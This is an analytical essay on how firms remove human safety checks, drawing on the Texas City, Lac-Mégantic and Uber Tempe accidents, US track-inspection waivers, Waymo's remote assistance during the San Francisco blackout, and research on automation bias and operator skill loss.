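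The view holds up well for lifts, where most of the safeguards existed before the attendants left. It holds up less well where speed brings an immediate advantage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes how financial firms adopted algorithmic trading before markets had adequate circuit breakers, which contributed to sudden crashes. The markets recovered, so regulators could add better circuit breakers afterwards. Adding safeguards after an accident is a reasonable plan when the accident is small enough to learn from, but a much worse one when the first accident strikes a whole fleet.

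The answer could also become impossible to refute if supporters of the view count every safe machine as proof that the pressures work and explain away every dangerous one as still in its period of chaos. They should accept as counterevidence any industry where firms removed people without an adequate replacement, outsiders kept getting hurt for years, and neither courts nor regulators forced a change.

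Cost pressure also continues after the operator is gone. A lift's brake is reliable only if a mechanic maintains and tests it, and a landlord who has saved an attendant's wages can try to save on the mechanic too. Where the law sets how often the brake must be tested and an inspector can close the lift, it is much harder for the landlord to cut back on this work.

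## Whether checks were removed too early: the accident record

Safety scientists who blame cost pressure and engineers who trust automation agree that firms remove people to save money, but disagree about whether firms do so before the machinery can work without those people. Official accident investigations are useful evidence because investigators can obtain staffing plans, budgets and internal emails that companies rarely publish. This section covers three past accidents, at a refinery, on a railway and in a test car, and the inspection of American railway track, where the cuts are only now beginning.

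### The refinery at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. For three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower without letting any out. The tower overflowed into a disposal drum with an open stack, and the liquid shot out of the stack and caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

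According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the loss of the check began with cost cuts in 1999. BP had just merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, and told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. Texas City came close to the target, partly by giving one control-room operator two units that had each had their own operator. Two years later the refinery added a third unit to the same job. By BP's own assessment, running all three steadily took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. That left an hour and a half for anything unusual, and a startup needs far more attention than steady running.

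The remaining operator relied on instruments to monitor the tower. Shortly before the explosion, the level gauge showed the liquid at about 8 feet and falling, when it was actually at 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm never sounded, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to see through. The control system displayed the flows into and out of the unit on different screens and did not compare them. Managers knew before the startup that the gauge and the sight glass were faulty, but nobody repaired them. The tower also had no automatic control to prevent overfilling.

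BP had therefore economised on both staff and machinery, rather than replacing the second operator with better machinery. In 2004, after years of staff cuts, the refinery's managers described their strategy as relying on people and procedures where possible instead of buying new hardware.

The Chemical Safety Board found that the unit had too few staff for a startup, and it listed budget cuts that impaired safety among the root causes. The operator, working alone, had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The Board did not claim that a second operator would certainly have prevented the explosion. A second person would have seen the same false level, and BP had not trained its operators to calculate how much liquid was building up. But somebody with time to compare the two screens might have noticed that nothing was leaving the tower.

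The best evidence that BP cut the post too early predates the accident, so it does not depend on hindsight. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 called for a second control-room operator during startups, but managers did not apply this to the section that exploded. Five months before the explosion, an experienced supervisor warned again that the three units needed two operators.

The Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* reported that BP accepted the accident was preventable. But a spokesman quoted in EHS Today's *CSB* pointed out that BP's own investigation had not named budget decisions as root causes. BP stressed that its staff could have prevented the explosion by following procedures. That may be true, but a second operator is useful partly because people don't always follow procedures.

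Rasmussen's warning that rare disasters need different measures from everyday injuries applies almost exactly to Texas City, where managers mostly tracked injuries. Three workers died there in 2004, yet the site reported its best-ever injury rate that summer. Senior executives considered intervening but decided against it because injury rates had improved. In 2003, managers had stopped basing bonuses partly on whether work to prevent fires and explosions was completed. The share of this work finished on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

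Penalties were also small compared with the potential savings from cutting costs. In the 20 years before the explosion, the federal workplace safety regulator collected $77,860 in penalties from the site. A 1994 review had estimated that matching leaner competitors would save Amoco at least $22 million at Texas City and one other refinery. Still, cost pressure did not make the full 25% cut inevitable, since the head of one BP refinery considered it unsafe and refused to carry it out in full.

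### The oil train at Lac-Mégantic

Late on 5 July 2013, a driver working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, and went to a hotel. Early the next morning the train rolled seven miles downhill, reached 65 mph and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic. The fires and explosions killed 47 people.

The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway had begun running trains on this route without a conductor, the second member of the crew, in 2012. The obvious motive is saving a conductor's wages. None of the 18 findings on causes in the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* mentions cost, although the headline of DeSmog's *Report Reveals Cost Cutting Measures At Heart Of Lac-Megantic Oil Train Disaster* blames cost-cutting.

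No new technology took over the conductor's work. In 2012 Canada's National Research Council had warned that cutting a crew to one "without appropriate operational changes and technological intervention diminishes safety". The regulator, Transport Canada, did not require the railway to add any such technology.

The train ran away because several protections failed in turn:

1. The driver set seven hand brakes, which were too few. He tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes would hold the train by themselves.
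2. He left the lead locomotive running to maintain the air pressure, although it was smoking heavily and spraying oil. He and a traffic controller agreed to deal with it in the morning. Only his taxi driver questioned this.
3. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters correctly shut it down. The railway could not reach anyone who knew locomotives, so it sent a track foreman, and nobody started another engine.
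4. The air brakes slowly lost pressure. An automatic brake should have backed them up, but the leak was too gradual to trigger it. A safety device on the locomotive might have applied the brakes when firefighters switched off the electrical breakers, but nobody had wired it to do so.

The Transportation Safety Board examined whether a conductor would have made a difference at the first two steps. Its tests showed that one person could set enough hand brakes in a reasonable time. In a survey of the railway's trains, two-person crews met the company's minimum more consistently than lone drivers did. But the minimum for this train was nine hand brakes, which would not have held it either. A conductor might have insisted on shutting down the smoking engine, but the driver had already consulted a colleague, who had agreed with him. The investigators could not conclude whether running the train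 with one person contributed to either mistake.

The disaster is therefore weak evidence that a second person would have saved the town, but much stronger evidence that the railway removed that person carelessly. At Transport Canada's insistence, the railway had assessed the risks of one-person trains, but it concentrated on trains in motion and overlooked the risks of a lone driver securing a train at the end of a shift. It gave drivers very little of the training it had promised and never inspected how those working alone secured their trains at Nantes. Transport Canada did not check whether the promised safeguards were in place, although its regional inspectors had concerns.

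A mechanical safeguard might have helped more than a conductor. The siding beside the train had a derail, a device that throws a runaway vehicle off the rails before it reaches the main line. But the railway used the siding to store wagons and left its oil trains on the main line, which was convenient and efficient. Engineers who prefer good equipment to extra staff can fairly cite this case.

People near the railway also had far more to lose from an accident than before. The railway's dangerous goods traffic in Canada grew by 280% between 2011 and 2012, almost entirely because of crude oil. It did not increase its liability insurance, so more of the cost of an accident would fall on others.

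### The test car in Tempe

Uber's self-driving test cars originally carried two employees, a safety driver behind the wheel and a second person who monitored the software and recorded data. In late 2017 Uber began sending out cars with only the safety driver, arguing that the second employee had been there for data and not for safety.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.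 Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside marked crosswalks. The safety driver was looking down towards her phone.

The car's emergency braking was switched off whenever the computer was driving, so Uber relied on the safety driver to step in. This was only months after Uber had cut the number of people in the car from two to one.

The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors. It concluded that removing the second employee had given the driver more to do and taken away a protection against complacency. Managers could review video of their drivers but rarely did. With a colleague in the next seat, the driver would probably have been less willing to look at a phone for long, even if the colleague was looking at a laptop and might not have seen Herzberg either. The second employee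 may therefore have provided more safety than the job description suggested.

Of the three accidents, this one has the clearest official finding that removing a person weakened a check. The evidence that cost motivated the change is weaker. After the change, Uber could run twice as many cars with the same staff, but the NTSB criticized the company's risk management, not its budget.

### Track inspection, a case still in progress

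American safety rules from 1971 require railways to inspect most busy track by eye twice a week, with inspectors walking along it or riding slowly over it. Automated track inspection uses sensors on rail vehicles, including ordinary freight trains, to measure the track's geometry, meaning how far apart the rails are, whether they are level and how well they line up. FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* explains that the sensors measure track under the weight of a loaded train and can catch small irregularities that people miss.

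The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, which supports the technology, says that automated inspection found more than ten times as many defects as visual inspection in some trials. But the two methods find different kinds of defects. A critic quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet, lists defects that the automated cars cannot detect, including broken joint bars, rails that have pulled apart, washouts, bad ties (the beams under the rails) and missing fasteners. Cameras and ground-penetrating radar could find some of these, but the regulator's new terms require only geometry measurement.

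Both methods can also miss defects they are supposed to find. Some rail near Lac-Mégantic had worn down by up to 25 mm. The measuring car did not record this wear because the rail was too misshapen for a correct reading, and inspectors overlooked the marks where wheels had been striking the joints. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada treated the wear as a separate hazard, not as a cause of the derailment. In Montana in 2021, an Amtrak derailment killed three passengers even though an inspector was still checking the track. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents* reports that the inspector had probably missed track defects because of his workload.

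The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), has changed course several times. It approved trials in 2018, let the freight railway BNSF expand its trial in 2021, and refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern in 2022. An advisory group met 11 times to review the trials but could not agree. In 2024 the agency proposed a rule that, according to Trains' *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*, would have required railways to ensure that automated inspection did not eliminate jobs.

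In April 2025 the railways' trade association asked for much less visual inspection. Opponents in the U.S. Senate (2025) accepted that the technology works but warned against relying on it too much. That December the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted a five-year waiver on stricter terms:

| | Railways' request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Twice a month | Once a week |
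| Automated geometry measurement | Monthly | Monthly |
| Time to act on a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to act on a severe geometry defect | 48 hours | At once |
| If defects exceed the limits | Return to the old schedule after two months | Return to it the next week |

A defect is severe if trains would have to slow by two or more speed classes to run over it legally. The time limits start when a qualified person has checked the data.

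With fewer inspections, defects that only a person can find, such as a broken joint bar, go unseen for longer. If the bar breaks at a random moment, inspections are evenly spaced and the inspector always notices the break, it will go unseen for an average of 1.75 days under the old rule and 3.5 days under the waiver. Under the railways' request, the average would have been about 7.6 days. Railways also make extra inspections, for example after bad weather, which should help them find some washouts sooner. Whether the longer wait matters depends on how often such defects derail trains before anyone sees them.

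The trials do not show whether visual inspections were cut too early. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reports the railways' claim that safety improved in tests by BNSF and Norfolk Southern even when visual inspections fell to twice a month. The trade association also says that automated inspection has sometimes cut geometry defects by 90%. But railways in the trials added automated measurement while reducing visual inspection, so a fall in geometry defects shows only that measuring geometry helps. It doesn't show that the inspectors were unnecessary. Several railways never went below the legal minimum of visual inspections. A fair test would add the same measurement to two similar groups of lines, reduce visual inspection on only one, and compare all defects and derailments.

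The waiver should produce better data, because railways must report how far they have reduced visual inspections and notify the FRA of every derailment. However, the automatic return to twice-weekly inspection depends only on geometry defects, so a line could meet both limits while its joint bars and fasteners deteriorated. The FRA can pause or cancel the waiver for other reasons, but its staff would first have to notice the problem.

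CSX, a large freight railway, planned to start using the waiver on more than 3,000 miles of route on 1 July 2026. If it started on time, it will have its first full year of results in mid-2027. The FRA says it will examine the first year's results before it considers further cuts.

### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators study places where something has gone wrong, which makes their reports a biased sample. Suppose 500 of 1,000 similar plants have removed an operator, and this makes no difference to safety. If ten plants have a major accident, about five of them will have removed one. Investigators at those five will find an empty post, and some will reasonably call the plant understaffed. Anyone who reads only their reports will see a link between removing operators and accidents, even though there is none.

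The three accidents here are also a biased sample, since each was chosen because a company had removed someone. Early warnings like those at Texas City help only to a point, because many plants that cut staff without trouble probably have similar warnings in their files.

Trains with a single crew member, which run in Europe, Australia, New Zealand and parts of the United States, are the closest thing to a comparison group. The Transportation Safety Board concluded from this experience that one-person operation can be safe if railways identify the risks and control them with technology and procedures. This is evidence that not every cut is dangerous. But these railways prepared well, often with extra technology, so their record doesn't show the effect of removing the second person alone.

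Running a train with only one person could plausibly make accidents more or less likely. A lone driver may pay closer attention, having nobody to talk to or rely on, but also has nobody to catch mistakes and may take more shortcuts. Studies for the FRA found that conductors help drivers to plan and solve problems, and that positive train control, which can stop a train automatically, would not replace all of that help. In Canada, investigators found that one-person operation had contributed to a 1996 accident on the Quebec North Shore and Labrador Railway. Managers, employees and officials then agreed on conditions meant to make lone operation equally safe, but the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic did not have to adopt them.

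The statistics are poor. The FRA said in 2016 that it had no reliable data to show whether one-person crews were more or less safe than larger ones. It later decided that a two-person rule was unnecessary, then adopted one in 2024, and the railways challenged the reversal in court (Chiem, 2026, *Railroads, Feds Spar Over Train Crew Size Rule In 11th Circ*).

A railway's own clean record proves as little as the hypothetical chemical plant's decade without an accident. The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic cited its earlier experience with one-person trains to reassure Transport Canada. The line through Nantes carried two freight trains a day, or about 730 a year. Even if all of them had run with a lone driver and without an accident, the true risk could still have been as high as 1 in 240 per trip, at the 95% confidence level. If disasters normally happened once in a million trips, researchers would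 need around ten million trips with each crew size to begin to detect a doubling of the risk, because they would then be comparing roughly 20 disasters with ten.

The lack of a measured rise in accidents is therefore weak evidence that a cut was safe, and three disasters are weak evidence that cuts are usually dangerous. The Long Island Rail Road's record is also weak evidence. Since the 1970s, a waiver has let the railway inspect its track by eye once a week if it also measures the track every quarter. The record is long, but it covers a single commuter railway, and the FRA treats commuter lines separately because their trains and operations differ so much from freight.

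### How far control was lost

The accident record shows that firms sometimes remove people before anything adequate has replaced them. BP did so at Texas City, where cost clearly contributed. Uber did so at Tempe, though the role of cost is less certain. At Lac-Mégantic the railway reduced the crew without adequate safeguards, but nobody can say whether this caused the disaster. How often such cuts lead to accidents is unknown.

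Nobody in the three cases wanted to lose control, and neither an attacker nor a machine was trying to take it. People lost control of one tower, one train or one car, which is loss of control only in the weaker engineering sense. They still had the means to restore the missing checks. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended extra control-room operators for startups at Texas City, and BP promised to remove the open disposal stacks from all five of its American refineries. The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic stopped running one-person trains and stopped carrying crude oil. Uber put two employees in each car when it resumed road tests. It told investigators that its new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

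These repairs were possible partly because the cuts were recent or incomplete. The driver at Lac-Mégantic had worked with a conductor on both of his previous trips, so the railway still had people who knew the job. Texas City had two experienced technicians who could have helped with the startup, but managers had assigned them to another unit that day.

Track inspection could turn out differently if the cuts last longer. Under the waiver, a railway with too many geometry defects must return to twice-weekly visual inspections within days. It can do so only if it still has enough inspectors, and a railway that has halved its inspections will be tempted to employ fewer inspectors too.

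## What driverless cars show about thin human supervision

American railways have only begun to cut inspections, but driverless taxi companies have already removed the driver, in stages. Uber cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one a few months before the death in Tempe. *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018) reports that Waymo then became the first company allowed to test in California without a safety driver, while 60 others still needed one. The people who remained moved to control rooms. Waymo's application for driverless testing included a training course of about three weeks for "fleet response specialists", now usually called remote assistants.

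Safety drivers had not always been an effective check. Coren reports that a Waymo minivan crashed in June 2018 after its driver fell asleep and accidentally switched off the self-driving software.

California's current rules require the same sequence. A company must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). That distance is too short to measure safety. Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car with five times that rate would still have a 39% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

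### What a remote assistant does

Much of what outsiders know about this job comes from letters that seven companies wrote to Edward Markey, a US senator, in early 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares Aurora's assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The assistants can offer information or advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate the truck.

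Waymo's letter describes how a request travels:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question.
2. Software passes the question to a free assistant who has the right certification.
3. The assistant answers it or suggests a path, for example around an obstacle.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors show, and follows or rejects it.
5. The assistant goes back into the pool and takes a question from another car.

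Human staff take seconds on average to answer a car's request, and the car has usually resolved the problem itself by then. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person operates the vehicle from a distance. Waymo says it has never done this, though it has a tool, used only in training, that can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. Tesla says in its letter that its operators may take control as a last resort and drive at up to 10 mph. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends Waymo's approach, says the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide use true remote driving.

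If the connection fails, remote advice is safer than remote driving, provided that the car can operate safely on its own while it waits. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith doubts that it always can. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a car that stops in a live traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, may not merit its official classification as a vehicle that needs no human backup.

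A remote assistant is also a narrower check than a safety driver. An attentive safety driver can see that the car is about to make a mistake even when the software registers no uncertainty. Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars continuously and normally help only when a car signals uncertainty, so it is much harder for them to correct mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

### What Markey's investigation found

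Markey's office published its findings in March 2026. In Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the main result is that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles need help. Their other answers varied widely:

| Company | One-way signal delay, in milliseconds | Where assistants work | Can they drive remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |
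| May Mobility | 100–140, 500 at worst | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | United States | No |

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence, though Waymo trains them in local road rules. No federal standard sets a maximum delay or minimum qualifications. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Senator Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and is drafting a bill.

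When remote staff advise a car rather than drive it, the time a request spends waiting for a free person matters far more than signal delay. A two-minute wait is 480 times as long as the signal delay between Waymo's cars and the Philippines. Markey's office emphasizes signal delay, but the research it cites for a danger level of 300 milliseconds is about remote driving.

The office's criticism of the companies' main safeguard is stronger. All seven said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. This weakness is hard to avoid because a car requests help when its software is uncertain, which is also when it is least able to recognise a wrong answer.

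### How many cars each assistant covers

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, or somewhat fewer cars per assistant if we count only those on the road.

Tesla kept human monitors in its cars for longer. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* reports that they had apparently gone from its Austin cars by August 2026. The evidence is a crowdsourced tracker that logged 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, none with a monitor on board. However, some earlier Tesla rides that looked unsupervised had remote human drivers connected, so an empty seat does not prove that nobody is supervising the car.

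Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three driverless cars, partly because they feared taxi drivers would lose their jobs. Human Progress, a website enthusiastic about new technology, says the regulators have since loosened the rule.

Even a high ratio of operators to cars might not help if a single fault stopped the cars and disconnected them from their operators. On 31 March 2026, a system failure at Baidu stalled nearly 100 cars in Wuhan. Regulators then imposed restrictions, but Caixin Global (2026) reports that Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide still added a combined total of about 450 cars that spring.

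### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive reports that the main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, when some 130,000 customers had no electricity. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a human assistant that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. This worked for several hours, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 pm, however, requests rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions.

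Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo added that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of all the stops. Somebody had to fetch the car in the remaining cases, of which the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counted at least 63.

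The stopped cars obstructed emergency services, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car out of the way. Another blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue while a dispatcher waited on hold. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, and one call lasted 53 minutes.

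Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had by his own account called the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). But most of the incidents the city recorded came between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, because cars that have stopped taking passengers still have to drive back to their depots.

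Waymo had also had a warning. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

In its filing, Waymo attributes the backlog to the number of requests, but in an earlier statement, quoted in an article reposted by LightSource, it also blamed the outage's effect on local connectivity. If cars had trouble reaching the assistants, extra staff would have helped less. Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone, for example when one stopped car blocks another and the assistants answer them in the wrong order. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars quoted by Fortune (2025), saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of a software failure in the cars.

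### When every car asks at once

A team of remote assistants that seems too large on most days can be far too small in an emergency. If each answer takes 30 seconds, one assistant can give 120 answers an hour, and seventy can give 8,400, or 2.8 for each of 3,000 cars. The team falls behind when the cars average more requests than that. Waymo keeps its real request rates secret, so any rates used here are assumed.

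Suppose each car asks for help once an hour on an ordinary day. The 3,000 requests will keep 25 assistants busy on average and leave 45 with nothing to do. If the cars ask independently, the hourly total will rarely differ from 3,000 by more than about 160. A team of 30 can answer 3,600 requests an hour, so a manager with a year of such figures could cut the team to that size and waiting times would hardly change.

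Suppose a blackout raises the rate to six requests per car. In an hour, 18,000 requests arrive, the 70 assistants answer 8,400, and the queue grows by 9,600. Keeping up would take 150 assistants.

If the cars have to wait for answers, the queue cannot keep growing at that rate, because a waiting car sends no new requests. At six requests per hour of driving, the fleet settles with about 1,400 cars moving and 1,600 stopped, since 1,400 moving cars send as many requests as 70 assistants can answer. Each stopped car waits about 11 minutes for an answer. With the smaller team of 30, which looked adequate all year, 2,400 cars are stopped and each waits 40 minutes.

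The real blackout affected only the part of the fleet in one city. Suppose all 829 cars had been in the area at once, and the other 2,171 had each kept requesting help once an hour. The assistants would have fallen behind once each of the 829 cars requested help more than about 7.5 times an hour, or once every eight minutes. A car that meets one dark junction after another could reach that rate even if it requested help at only some of them.

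Sharing assistants saves money because cars usually need help at different times. Putting a driver in every car costs much more, but there are always as many drivers as cars. The blackout also overloaded the people who might have helped when assistants didn't answer. The emergency hotline had long queues, and Transport Topics reports that a passenger in a stopped car gave up on customer support after about three minutes and walked.

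### Asking people less often

Waymo reduced the cars' need for confirmation rather than hiring enough assistants for the next blackout, most of whom would have had little to do on other days. In its post, Waymo explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and was now refining them "to match our current scale". It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more information and ask less often. At a city hearing in March 2026, its product director Chinmay Jain said that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

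This looks a lot like drift. A company added a human check out of caution, growth made the check expensive, and the company relaxed it after a mostly good record. Crossing a dark junction is no safer when the fleet is larger, even though each confirmation is harder to supply.

There are also good engineering reasons for the change. An answer that arrives ten minutes late can do more harm than no check at all, as in the case of the delayed ambulance. Information about a regional outage also helps a car determine why a signal is dark. Waymo also added a different check, an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner.

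The best evidence would be how often assistants had told a car not to cross. If they did so once in 1,000 requests, and one in 100 of those cars would otherwise have crashed, the check would prevent 0.07 crashes over 7,000 requests, and dropping it would clearly be right. If they did so once in 50 requests, and one in ten of those cars would otherwise have crashed, the check would prevent 14 crashes in a single evening. Waymo logs every interaction, so it can presumably work out how often assistants stopped a car. Markey asked what share of sessions led a person to change a car's plan, and Waymo withheld the figure as a trade secret.

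On the public evidence, the change looks like sound engineering for blackouts, but Waymo's staffing plans are more worrying. Waymo told Markey in a letter that requests per mile have fallen, that it expects them to keep falling, and that staffing "will change accordingly". If it sizes the team by ordinary demand, each software improvement will leave fewer people to handle an emergency that nobody has prepared the cars for, such as an earthquake that damages both roads and phone networks.

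Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, said Waymo needed a workforce that could expand quickly in emergencies, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo's representatives would not say when they would increase capacity. Zoox, a rival owned by Amazon, wrote in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. Zoox loses fares this way, but it keeps its fleet to the number of cars its assistants can help.

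### California's freeway ban

Remote assistance is least useful at high speed. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 290 metres in the ten seconds a remote assistant might take to answer. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* reports Koopman's view that Waymo's software struggles with subtle details, such as a gap between two traffic cones. A car that misclassifies such a gap as an open lane may detect no uncertainty, and so won't request help in time.

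Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. It paused freeway rides the following May after its cars had driven into construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* recounts that the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and returned to freeways in July with updated software. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

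On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions under which its cars could drive on freeways, but three more cars drove into closed lanes on 9 November. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) counts 11 such incidents since the start of October. These incidents led to a second recall, of about 4,500 cars.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day. It is still testing on freeways outside California, but with trained people behind the wheel, which restores the human check it had removed. It could do this at once because it still employs such drivers.

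Waymo said the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. The ban is an unusually good example of outside correction because the state acted within a week, without waiting for a death. The case is less encouraging about self-correction, because a pause, a recall, a software update and tighter limits had all failed to keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes, even though the company has a low rate of injury crashes on city streets and strong commercial reasons to fix its freeway driving.

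The state could act quickly because, as in the Cruise case, it was obvious whose cars had failed. A video of the car passing the highway patrol had circulated widely, and a single agency had the power to withdraw permission. San Francisco had no such power during the blackout, so its mayor had to call the company. A shortage of remote assistants is also much harder to see than a car in a construction zone. As long as companies keep their request rates secret, the public may not learn that a team is too small until the cars stop.

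## Whether human supervisors still work, and whether lost control can be restored

Waymo could put trained people back behind the wheel on freeways because its cars still had steering wheels and it still employed drivers. A firm that no longer has manual controls, or people who can use them, will find it much harder to restore a human check. The check is also worth restoring only if those people are still good at the job, and someone who has spent years watching a machine may have lost the skill.

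### The work that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains, with examples from process plants and aircraft, how automation can make an operator's job harder. Engineers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that the engineers could not automate, which tend to be rare and difficult, and lose the easy daily work that kept them in practice.

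An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After watching an automated plant for long enough, the experienced operator may lose this skill and overshoot like a novice. If a fault then forces them to take over, they can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

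Taking over also takes time. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In Tempe, Uber's car hit Elaine Herzberg less than six seconds after detecting her. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that do their damage within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. When a failure is somewhat slower, operators can delay the damage with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator. They can work out what is wrong only if they have several minutes.

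Even watching is hard to sustain. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 in which highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails, as one did at Texas City. Having operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

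The first supervisors of an automated plant are often its former manual operators, and Bainbridge worried that plants were relying on skills that the next generation would never acquire. A firm that judges its staffing by the first few years may therefore be judging it by the most skilled supervisors it will ever have. Training should also increase as machinery becomes more reliable, because operators get less practice from real faults. But a plant that almost never needs its operators looks to a manager like an obvious place to save on training.

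### How often people catch a machine's errors

Experiments confirm that people rely too much on machines, but how often they do so varies widely. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, cites classic flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had not flagged, or followed its faulty prompts. They made these errors about 55% of the time, even when the information they needed was in front of them.

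Recent experiments have produced much lower figures. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made an identification, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. Members of the general public switched to a wrong answer on the system's advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did so in 3.9%.

Medical experts did about as badly as the public in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which asked them to judge the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer on whether the figure was above 25%. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the experts must have given in to wrong advice at a higher rate than this. They did not give in more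 often under time pressure, but their errors were larger when they gave in under it.

These low figures probably make human supervision of machinery look better than it is. In both experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, but someone watching a control-room screen often has no answer of their own to compare. The experiments also counted only cases where people followed bad advice. They didn't count cases where the machine gave no warning and the person missed the problem, which a remote assistant or control-room operator also has to guard against.

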